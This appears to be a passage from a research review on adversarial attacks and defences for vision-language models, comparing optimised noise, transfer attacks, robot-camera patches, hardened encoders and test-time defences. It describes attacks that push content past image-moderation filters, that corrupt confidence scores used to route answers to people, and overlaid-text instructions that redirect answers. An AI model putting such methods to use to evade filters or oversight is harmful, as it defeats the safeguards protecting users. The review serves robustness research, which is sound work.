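Random noise can undo part of the damage caused by optimised noise. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) added Gaussian noise to images attacked with optimised noise at a budget of 4. Moderate amounts raised average accuracy on these images across eight classification datasets, while larger amounts lowered accuracy on both attacked and clean images. Optimised noise depends on a precise arrangement of small changes, which random noise can disrupt before it hides the content of the picture.

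Some studies find random noise harmful. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that Gaussian noise, which it describes as slight, lowered the MM-Vet scores of MiniGPT-4 and InternVL2 by about 10% in relative terms, and LLaVA-1.5's by less. MM-Vet has only 218 open-ended questions, so chance may account for some of the drop. But strong random noise clearly does harm, as the shot noise in VLM-RobustBench did. A control with random noise is therefore informative only if its strength matches that of the optimised noise.

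### Noise compared with a small crop

Comparing noise with a crop requires a common scale of visible change, and LPIPS is one candidate. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) measured an LPIPS distance of 0.067 for optimised noise with a budget of 8. Cropping two pixels and resizing the image gave 0.074, and resaving the original image as a nearly lossless JPEG gave 0.006. By this measure, the noise changes a picture about as much as a crop too small to notice.

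Optimised noise seems to do much more damage than simple manipulation, though no study measured both on the same questions. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' tests, cropping or padding an image by 4 to 16 pixels changed 4% of LLaVA-1.5's answers on average, including answers that changed from wrong to right. Optimised noise with a budget of only 4 lowered the same model's overall accuracy on GQA by 20 points. The question sets differ, and LPIPS may misjudge how visible optimised noise is to people, but these two problems alone are unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

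Optimised noise can also target specific failures, which a fixed edit can't do. Khanmohammadi and colleagues optimised noise to change a model's confidence without changing its answer. Some systems use confidence to decide whether to accept an answer or pass the question to a person. For seven confidence scores, the researchers measured the probability that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one, which is 0.5 by chance. For four models on three question sets, the median was 0.72 to 0.83 on clean images and at most 0.09 with the noise, so wrong answers nearly always scored higher than correct ones.

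To do this, the attacker had to know which answers were correct. An attacker who instead guessed which were correct from the model's confidence on unperturbed inputs lowered the value only to between 0.29 and 0.44, still worse than chance. Both attacks require access to the model's gradients.

### Trying many simple changes

A tester without gradients can compensate by making many attempts. If each simple change breaks an answer with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of k changes breaks it is

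1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each of 20 changes independently has a 5% chance of breaking an answer, the chance that at least one of them breaks it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Changes that each look almost harmless could therefore break most answers together.

Independence fails because some questions are much more fragile than others. Suppose each change breaks half of the answers to the most fragile tenth of the questions and no others. The average is still 5%, but 20 attempts now break only about 10% of all answers. More generally, if attempts are independent for each question but questions differ in fragility, the formula with the average p always overestimates the share of broken answers.

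The 27 edits tested by Rosenfeld and colleagues, described earlier, also tended to fail on the same images. Their results by type of edit show how this varies with the kind of change:

| Model and edits | Average edit | Any edit, if independent | Any edit, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 2 rotations | 8% | 15% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 8 crops or paddings | 7% | 44% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 8 sideways shifts | 6% | 39% | 17% |
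| GPT-4o, 2 rotations | 8% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-4o, 8 sideways shifts | 8% | 49% | 19% |
| GPT-4o, 6 overlaid texts | 34% | 92% | 92% |

Tilting pictures left and tilting them right affected largely different images, so the second attempt added about as much as the first. Eight shifts of different lengths affected mostly the same images, so together they achieved only about as much as three independent attempts. A tester with few attempts should therefore choose changes that differ from one another.

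The 92% for overlaid text matches the prediction, but that doesn't mean the six texts acted independently. They included "Answer 'Maybe'" and an instruction to answer "I don't know". If GPT-4o followed those two on nearly every picture and ignored the rest, the numbers would be about the same. A model that follows a written instruction has not misperceived the picture, so these failures differ in kind from those caused by a shift.

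A model's answers are more likely to change under visual edits when the model is uncertain. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the correlation between an image's stability and the model's confidence was 0.76, and accuracy was 88% on stable images, compared with 79% overall. Many of the answers that a tester can change through repeated attempts are therefore ones the model was likely to get wrong anyway, and some of the changes correct a mistake. Optimised noise depends less on existing uncertainty, since it can ruin almost any description.

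### Transfer noise on six commercial models

A tester without access to the model's weights can either try simple changes repeatedly or use a transfer attack. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) introduced a strong transfer attack called O-Attack. Like M-Attack, it optimises random crops of an image to resemble a target picture, using three CLIP models as surrogates. It compares vectors from several late layers, rather than only the final embeddings, and also uses captions of the two pictures. In each step, it switches off random parts of the surrogates to keep the noise from depending on details of one network. The objective rewards a high average similarity across surrogates and crops, and penalises differences between them.

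With a budget of 16 and a threshold of 0.5, O-Attack's average ASR on ten commercial models was 77.1%, compared with 65.5% for M-Attack-V2. Nie and colleagues also tested whether the noise harms answers to questions, using 300 source images from VQAv2. The scores give partial credit for answers that only some people gave:

| Model | Clean | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | O-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
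| GPT-5.4 | 69.6% | 35.9% | 34.2% | 21.9% |
| Claude 4.6 | 45.2% | 16.1% | 10.8% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 67.6% | 42.3% | 34.4% | 22.3% |
| Grok 4.1 | 45.2% | 22.4% | 21.4% | 14.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78.8% | 36.7% | 31.0% | 20.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 57.5% | 22.2% | 13.1% | 10.3% |
| Average | 60.7% | 29.3% | 24.1% | 16.1% |

An attack can greatly reduce accuracy here even if it seldom makes a model report the target. M-Attack had an ASR of only 29.1% on GPT-5.4 but cut that model's accuracy nearly in half. The low scores of Claude and Grok on clean images suggest that the scoring rejected some correct answers because of their wording.

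O-Attack's average loss of 44.6 points is larger than the 34-point drop from the most harmful ordinary distortion in VLM-RobustBench. But the two tests used different models and questions, and that distortion probably cropped away most of the picture. The VQAv2 comparison includes no random noise or simple edit, so we can't tell how much of the loss came from the optimisation. Two older attacks with the same perturbation budget, AnyAttack and COA, had average attack success rates of only 2.1% and 0.6% on the ten commercial models. Noise of this strength evidently isn't enough by itself to insert the target, but those rates don't measure how much it would lower accuracy.

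O-Attack takes about 245 seconds per image on one consumer graphics card. Using three crops per step instead of ten cut this to 86 seconds but lowered the average ASR on six models from 81.4% to 71.7%. Blurring an image takes a fraction of a second and needs no surrogate. O-Attack sends no queries to the target model while it optimises, whereas trying 27 edits takes 27 queries, and the tester has to know the correct answer to recognise a success. On image-text matching, where the tester can also change the text, substituting a single word fooled unfamiliar models more often than low-budget noise did.

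A lower budget weakens O-Attack considerably. At a budget of 8, its average ASR on the six models was 47.7%. An attacker who needs the change to be hard to see therefore loses much of O-Attack's advantage over simple manipulation.

### Patches and noise on a robot's camera

In *When Alignment Fails*, Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025) compare optimised and simple changes on the same model, OpenVLA, a vision-language model trained to output motor commands instead of text. They tested it on simulated robot tasks from four suites, which test spatial relations, object recognition, different goals and long sequences of actions. For the optimised change, they used the model's gradients to create a patch that moves the robot's action as far as possible from the correct one, and placed it either on the robot's arm or among the objects in the scene. For the simple changes, they added several kinds of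 noise to the camera image.

Their comparison lacks the failure rate without any perturbation, but two later papers report one for OpenVLA on the same suites. *PLaW-VLA* (2026) lists an average success rate of 76.5%, and *StableVLA* (2026) gives rates that average 69.8%. The table converts these to failure rates:

| Condition | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised patch on the arm | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
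| Optimised patch in the scene | 64.0% | 66.8% | 77.8% | 94.6% | 75.4% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 76.2% | 96.7% | 83.3% | 83.3% | 84.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 21.4% | 86.7% | 19.0% | 66.7% | 48.5% |
| None, in *PLaW-VLA* | 15.3% | 11.6% | 20.8% | 46.3% | 23.5% |
| None, in *StableVLA* | 20.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% | 44.5% | 30.2% |

The arm patch did the most damage, but salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, did more damage than the optimised patch in the scene. Gaussian noise barely changed how often the robot failed on spatial and goal tasks. Nearly all of its effect came from the object suite and the long tasks, so the 48.5% average is a poor summary.

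The patches and the noise have no common perturbation budget. A patch can take any colours but covers only part of the image, whereas the noise covers all of it. The Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of 30 levels, which makes it far stronger than the optimised noise in most of the experiments above. The salt-and-pepper noise caused many more failures than the Gaussian noise, although its typical change may have been smaller. Its setting was 0.02, and if this is the share of pixels replaced, the typical change is about 21 levels for an evenly exposed picture.

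The comparison also lacks an unoptimised patch of the same size on the arm. Any patch there might hide the gripper or confuse the model about its position, so optimisation may not account for all of the 100%. Yan and colleagues ran each task only five times, and their rates are consistent with about 24 to 42 trials per suite (21.4% is nine out of 42). *OpenVLA* (2024), which introduced the model, used 500 trials per suite with each of three random seeds. Yan and colleagues also stopped each trial after 200 control steps, which may have made long tasks fail more often. Their average failure rate for speckle noise is 53.8% in the table but 83.3% in the text.

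A tester can also change the result by choosing the severity. *StableVLA* tested OpenVLA under perturbations at three severity levels, and the average failure rate rose with severity from 70% to 81% to 90%. OpenVLA-OFT, a version with different fine-tuning, failed 41% of the time at the highest level. Because failure rates vary this much, the 15-point gap between the arm patch and salt-and-pepper noise is weak evidence about how optimised and simple changes compare in general.

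### Which changes cause failures in ordinary use?

For ordinary use, the damage that each change can do has to be weighted by how often it occurs:

extra failures = Σ (share of inputs with the change) × (increase in the error rate)

Suppose a service receives a million pictures. If compression affects 200,000 of them and raises their error rate by 0.3 percentage points, it causes 600 extra errors. If 10,000 pictures are badly blurred and their error rate rises by 10 percentage points, that adds 1,000. If ten pictures contain optimised noise that causes an error 60% of the time, that adds six. These shares are invented, but optimised noise would have to be far more common than in this example to cause a similar number of errors.

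A benchmark average does not provide this estimate. VLM-RobustBench gives all its settings equal weight, although JPEG compression is common and rubber-sheet warping is rare. Very small edits may matter more than they appear to, because people crop and resize pictures all the time. In tests by Rosenfeld and colleagues, shifting images by 4 to 16 pixels changed 8% of GPT-4o's answers. Some of these changes turned wrong answers into right ones, so the error rate rose by less than 8 percentage points.

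The comparison changes when someone benefits from the failure, because that person chooses the input. Nie and colleagues tested image moderation by asking models whether pictures contained illegal activity, violence, sexual content or shocking content. On average across these four categories, O-Attack's noise reduced the share of unsafe pictures that GPT-5.5 recognised from 76.3% to 9.1%, and the share that Claude Opus 4.8 recognised from 65.7% to 1.0%. A person trying to get a forbidden picture past a filter needs only one version that works and can try simple edits as well as noise. The filter's failure rate under the most effective available change therefore matters more than its average failure rate on pictures from people who are not trying to evade it.

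## Do models hardened against optimised noise also resist other changes?

Models hardened against optimised noise mostly don't resist other changes. Training an encoder on such noise can double a model's accuracy under it, but even the best hardened encoder loses about as much accuracy to blur, fog and similar distortions as an ordinary one, and some hardened encoders lose more. Adding random noise to the image or rewording the question also helps against optimised noise, but nobody has shown that this protection works against an attacker who fully adapts to it.

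### Training an encoder on harmful noise

Adversarial training alternates between searching for harmful noise and training the model on images with that noise added. Each update makes the old noise less effective, so the next round computes new noise against the updated weights.

Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, give the objectives of the two standard methods for CLIP's vision encoder. TeCoA needs labelled images and minimises

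Σᵢ max −log p(yᵢ | xᵢ + δᵢ), with ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here the maximum is over the noise δᵢ, and p is the probability CLIP gives to the text "a photo of a ..." with the correct class name. FARE needs no labels. It keeps a frozen copy g₀ of the original encoder and minimises

Σᵢ max ‖g₀(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ + δᵢ)‖², with ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε

FARE trains a new encoder g to give a noisy image the embedding that the original encoder gave the clean one. The allowed noise includes zero, so the same objective also keeps the embeddings of clean images close to the originals. The new encoder can therefore replace the original in LLaVA without retraining the language model.

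Hardened models usually lose some accuracy on clean images. The encoder has to give nearly the same output for every version of an image within the noise budget, so it probably can't use details faint enough for the noise to imitate or erase.

Liu, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *AdPO*, tried to reduce this cost with preference optimisation, a technique that trains a model to favour one answer over another. A small vision-language model describes both the clean and the noisy version of an image. Training raises the probability of the first description given the clean image and lowers that of the second given the noisy one. A further term trains the model to give the clean description for the noisy image. Only the vision encoder changes, so it can move to a larger model afterwards. These are the scores for LLaVA-1.5-7B with encoders hardened at a budget of 4 and attacked at the same budget:

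| Encoder | COCO captions (CIDEr), clean | attacked | TextVQA, clean | attacked | VQAv2, clean | attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 37.1% | 0.0% | 74.5% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 88.3 | 35.3 | 20.7% | 9.3% | 63.2% | 31.7% |
| FARE | 102.4 | 40.9 | 27.6% | 10.9% | 68.3% | 30.5% |
| AdPO | 109.2 | 47.8 | 30.0% | 10.1% | 70.0% | 32.4% |

AdPO clearly keeps more clean performance than FARE and has a real lead on attacked captions. On attacked questions, they differ by two points or less, which is too little to distinguish reliably with 500 images. Hardening hurts reading most. With FARE, the model loses about a quarter of its clean accuracy on TextVQA but only 8% on VQAv2, as expected if hardened encoders discard fine detail.

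### The June 2026 study of hardened LLaVA models

FARE and similar methods start from CLIP and are designed to keep the encoder close to it. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) argue in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* that this limits how robust the encoder can become. They used larger-scale encoders that other researchers had trained adversarially on image-text pairs from the web. One of these, AdvXLCLIP-L, has the same architecture as LLaVA's ordinary CLIP encoder. Another, AdvXL-G, had further adversarial training on ImageNet.

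They connected each encoder to LLaVA-1.5-7B's language model and trained the combination in LLaVA's usual two stages. The first stage trains the connector on image-text pairs, and the second trains the connector and language model to follow instructions. In one version, they also made the second stage adversarial. They used three PGD steps with a budget of 4 to search for noise that raised the whole model's loss on the correct answer, then updated the connector and language model but not the encoder.

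The attacks covered two captioning sets and four question sets, with 500 images from each. The ordinary attack was 100 steps of Auto-PGD against a single reference answer. The stronger one used several reference answers, then attacked the surviving images again at higher numerical precision. The table gives averages over the captioning sets (CIDEr) and the question sets (accuracy):

| Encoder | Captions, clean | ε = 4 | ε = 8, stronger attack | Questions, clean | ε = 4 | ε = 8, stronger attack |
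|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 | 9.6 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 14.0% | 0.0% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 55.0 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 30.9% | 14.2% |
| AdvXL-G | 85.7 | 73.6 | 34.4 | 45.8% | 35.2% | 22.4% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 81.5 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 43.0% | 25.9% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, adversarial second stage | 92.1 | 81.2 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 43.0% | 30.2% |

AdvXLCLIP-L is much more robust than FARE and loses less performance on clean inputs. Most of the improvement comes from the encoder, and the adversarial second stage adds only a little, mainly under the stronger attack. Measured robustness also depends heavily on the attack used. At a budget of 8, FARE's caption score was 39.0 under the ordinary attack and 13.0 under the stronger one. AdPO, which had looked better than FARE, was similarly weak under the stronger attack.

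It's less clear why AdvXLCLIP-L does so well. Malik and colleagues credit adversarial training on images and text together, and say that large-scale training on images alone is not enough. But their image-only example is a smaller encoder trained on ImageNet, so it also differs in size and amount of data. AdvXLCLIP-L and FARE differ in both the amount of adversarial training and the requirement to stay close to CLIP.

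Adversarial training of the language model failed when the encoder was ordinary CLIP. The clean caption score fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and the stronger attack still reduced the score to zero. The frozen encoder still produced corrupted vectors, which may have held too little information for the language model to learn from. Adding a hardened encoder alongside the ordinary one didn't help much. In a separate set of fully fine-tuned models, the one with AdvXL-G alone kept a COCO caption score of 93.2 at a budget of 4, but the one with both encoders fell to 18.1, apparently because an attacker needs to corrupt only one of the two.

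Hardening protects against noise computed on ordinary surrogate models. Noise computed on CLIP with a budget of 8 lowered the FARE model's caption score only slightly, from 117.9 on clean images to 114.1. However, noise computed on the FARE model lowered the ordinary model's score to 44.9.

### The same encoders under blur, fog and other corruptions

Malik and colleagues also applied 15 ordinary corruptions at five levels of severity. Their measure is the share of the score lost between the mildest level and the strongest, (S₁ − S₅) / S₁. These are some of the results, in percent, with averages over all 15 corruptions in the last row:

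| Corruption | VQAv2: CLIP | FARE | AdvXLCLIP-L | OKVQA: CLIP | FARE | AdvXLCLIP-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 13.3 | 30.7 | 37.0 | 15.9 | 26.0 | 37.0 |
| Fog | 7.8 | 21.0 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 17.0 | 15.6 |
| Motion blur | 12.9 | 22.3 | 19.5 | 10.7 | 24.3 | 17.7 |
| Snow | 6.9 | 19.5 | 7.5 | 9.0 | 22.6 | 7.7 |
| Gaussian noise | 19.2 | 23.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 | 23.0 | 14.4 |
| Shot noise | 17.9 | 24.1 | 14.0 | 19.7 | 23.2 | 10.8 |
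| Glass blur | 28.0 | 24.6 | 23.7 | 35.6 | 29.9 | 18.8 |
| Elastic distortion | 15.4 | 16.2 | 13.6 | 17.9 | 12.7 | 11.9 |
| JPEG compression | 10.4 | 1.9 | −0.7 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Average of all 15 | 12.7 | 18.3 | 13.9 | 12.5 | 19.1 | 13.2 |

Optimised noise and ordinary corruptions evidently expose different, though overlapping, weaknesses, since large gains against the first did not bring gains against the second. Against optimised noise with a budget of 4, AdvXLCLIP-L raised VQAv2 accuracy from 28.4% to 57.8%, but its average loss under corruptions was slightly higher than ordinary CLIP's. FARE also helped a great deal against optimised noise, but its loss under corruptions was about 50% higher than CLIP's.

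Models hardened against optimised noise also resist some other changes, mostly those to fine detail. AdvXLCLIP-L lost less performance than CLIP under Gaussian noise, shot noise, glass blur and JPEG compression, but more when fog or low contrast made the whole picture fainter. A plausible reason is that lowering the contrast shrinks the differences between neighbouring pixels to the size of the changes that the encoder has learned to ignore. The effect was even larger on COCO captions, where the strongest contrast reduction cut AdvXLCLIP-L's score by 95% and CLIP's by 31%.

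The paper states that its encoders beat earlier hardened encoders under all types of corruption, but its own figures for contrast corruption contradict this. The text doesn't discuss the comparison with ordinary CLIP.

The measure also leaves out any damage already present at the mildest level. A model that scored 70% on clean images, 50% at level 1 and 45% at level 5 would show a loss of only 10%. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) gives some reassurance, as it compared ordinary CLIP with FARE, a similar method called Sim-CLIP and a large hardened encoder, and found that CLIP performed best under every type of corruption. Neither this comparison nor the table above includes the model with the adversarial second stage, so its resistance to corruptions is unknown.

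### Why random noise can undo optimised noise

Retraining takes a lot of compute, so some researchers change the image just before the model sees it. Malik and colleagues added random noise to attacked images and gave them to LLaVA with its ordinary encoder. Performance on these images rose from near zero to about the level of hardened models, while performance on clean images hardly changed.

In a linear model, random noise would push the score up as often as down, and the shift caused by the optimised noise would remain. Recovery implies that the attacked image sits in a small region where the model behaves abnormally, and that a random push tends to move it out. Consistent with this, adding random noise raised the similarity between the attacked and clean images' features from 0.53 to 0.71, and it moved the features of attacked images much further than those of clean ones. In the hardened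 model, the similarity was about 0.95 with or without random noise, so the noise had little damage to undo.

Several defences for CLIP use this difference in movement. *FPT-Noise* (2025) uses it to set the amount of noise for each image, and *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) compares the movement under weak and strong noise to determine how far to correct an image.

An attacker who knows about the added noise can prepare for it. Instead of maximising the loss for one image, the attacker maximises its average over many random versions:

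maximise E[L(x + δ + η)] over δ, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here η is the defender's random noise. This method, expectation over transformations (EOT), favours optimised noise that works across a wider region, so random noise is less likely to undo it. M-Attack-V2 uses random crops in a similar way, which may help explain why JPEG compression did little to stop it.

Random noise still helped considerably when Malik and colleagues attacked the model using expectation over transformation (EOT), but they acknowledge that it doesn't protect against a fully adaptive attacker with complete access. They call the noise a black-box defence, although the attacker in their tests has the model's weights and lacks only the details of the transformation.

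Other test-time defences have similar limits. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) notes that existing ones remain vulnerable to adaptive attacks, which are designed around a defence's mechanism. Strong attacks that aren't adaptive can also succeed. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) found that an earlier defence, which counters the attacker's noise with its own, gave little protection against 100 steps of PGD at a budget of 4. *ATAC* (2025), which corrects CLIP's image embedding directly, reports that some robustness remains under adaptive attack.

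### Rewording and splitting the question

*PDA* (Xu, Luo and Liu, 2026) leaves the image unchanged and varies the question, on the idea that noise optimised for one question may not produce the same error for every version of it. A language model writes five paraphrases and splits each into three simpler questions about visible facts. The vision-language model answers all 15. The language model then combines each group of three answers into one, and a majority vote among the five combined answers decides the final answer.

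In the main test, PGD noise had a budget of 2 and the model was LLaVA-1.5-7B. ImageNet-D consists of generated pictures of familiar objects in altered conditions:

| Defence | VQAv2, clean | attacked | ImageNet-D, clean | attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 44.5% | 62.5% | 24.8% |
| TeCoA | 78.7% | 68.9% | 61.3% | 56.9% |
| FARE | 82.8% | 70.3% | 64.0% | 51.1% |
| PDA | 87.1% | 75.4% | 75.8% | 57.0% |

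PDA does well without retraining the model or lowering its clean accuracy, though on the larger LLaVA model it takes 15.5 seconds per image instead of 4.5. The ImageNet-D result is less impressive than it looks because the paper's example questions offer two options, and if all the questions do, guessing would score 50%.

Xu and colleagues also tried EOT attacks, which averaged the loss over paraphrases, over ways of splitting the question, or over both:

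| Attack | VQAv2, no defence | PDA | ImageNet-D, no defence | PDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 45% | 75% | 25% | 57% |
| EOT over paraphrases | 41% | 72% | 20% | 53% |
| EOT over splits | 40% | 70% | 23% | 55% |
| EOT over both | 42% | 74% | 21% | 54% |

The paper concludes that PDA still helps when the attacker accounts for the defence. The results support this only weakly, because the attacks seem to have been much weaker than the strongest possible ones. Ordinary PGD targets the undefended model directly, yet the EOT attacks damaged that model more. EOT over both should work best against the full defence, but on VQAv2 it did less damage than EOT over splits alone. The final vote also provides no gradient, and the paper doesn't explain how the attack handled this.

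The attack was weak at larger budgets too. At a budget of 8, the undefended model still answered 39% of VQAv2 questions correctly, whereas the stronger attack by Malik and colleagues reduced the accuracy of LLaVA with ordinary CLIP to zero. A harder test for PDA would use noise optimised through the vision encoder alone. In Mei and colleagues' experiments, such noise harmed both captions and answers, so asking each question in 15 ways may recover much less.

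PDA can be combined with random augmentation, which varies the image slightly. Random augmentation raised accuracy on VQAv2 under attack to 70% by itself and to 80% with PDA. The paper reports no adaptive attack on this combination.

### Outside the noise budget

Hardening a model at one noise budget gives it some resistance at larger budgets, but less as the budget grows. LLaVA with an AdPO encoder hardened at a budget of 2 scored 62.7 on captioning under noise of that size and 40.7 at a budget of 4. At much larger budgets, a hardened model can do worse than an ordinary one. Malik and colleagues combined optimised noise with about 1,200 prompts meant to elicit toxic text. At a budget of 16, LLaVA gave 274 toxic replies with the hardened FARE encoder and 573 with ordinary CLIP. At 128, it gave 626 with FARE and 541 with CLIP.

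Geometric changes usually lie far outside these budgets, since even a one-pixel shift can turn black pixels white. The training objectives don't require the encoder to treat the shifted picture like the original. Elastic distortion was the only geometric change among the 15 corruptions, and it usually hurt hardened encoders slightly less than CLIP. The study included no rotations, crops, flips or small shifts, so this one favourable result is weak evidence that hardening helps against geometric changes in general.

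Hardening doesn't seem to help against misleading writing either. In the audit by Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, hardened CLIP encoders did worse than ordinary ones on photographs with misleading labels. Any protection they gained from reading less well was too small to prevent the lower score. Hufe and colleagues used a separate defence, switching off the attention heads that carry written words.

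TeCoA and FARE don't make CLIP more robust to changes in wording, because they change only its image encoder. Its text encoder responds to a typo exactly as before. Abad Rocamora and colleagues hardened the text encoder separately. During training, they tried 50 positions in each sentence, picked the most damaging one, then tried 50 characters there. On a set of news articles, accuracy under the worst single-character change they could find rose from 44.5% to 63.3%. Only models with both encoders hardened resisted attacks on both images and text. LLaVA reads its questions with a language model instead of CLIP's text encoder, so hardening both CLIP encoders would not address its sensitivity to wording.
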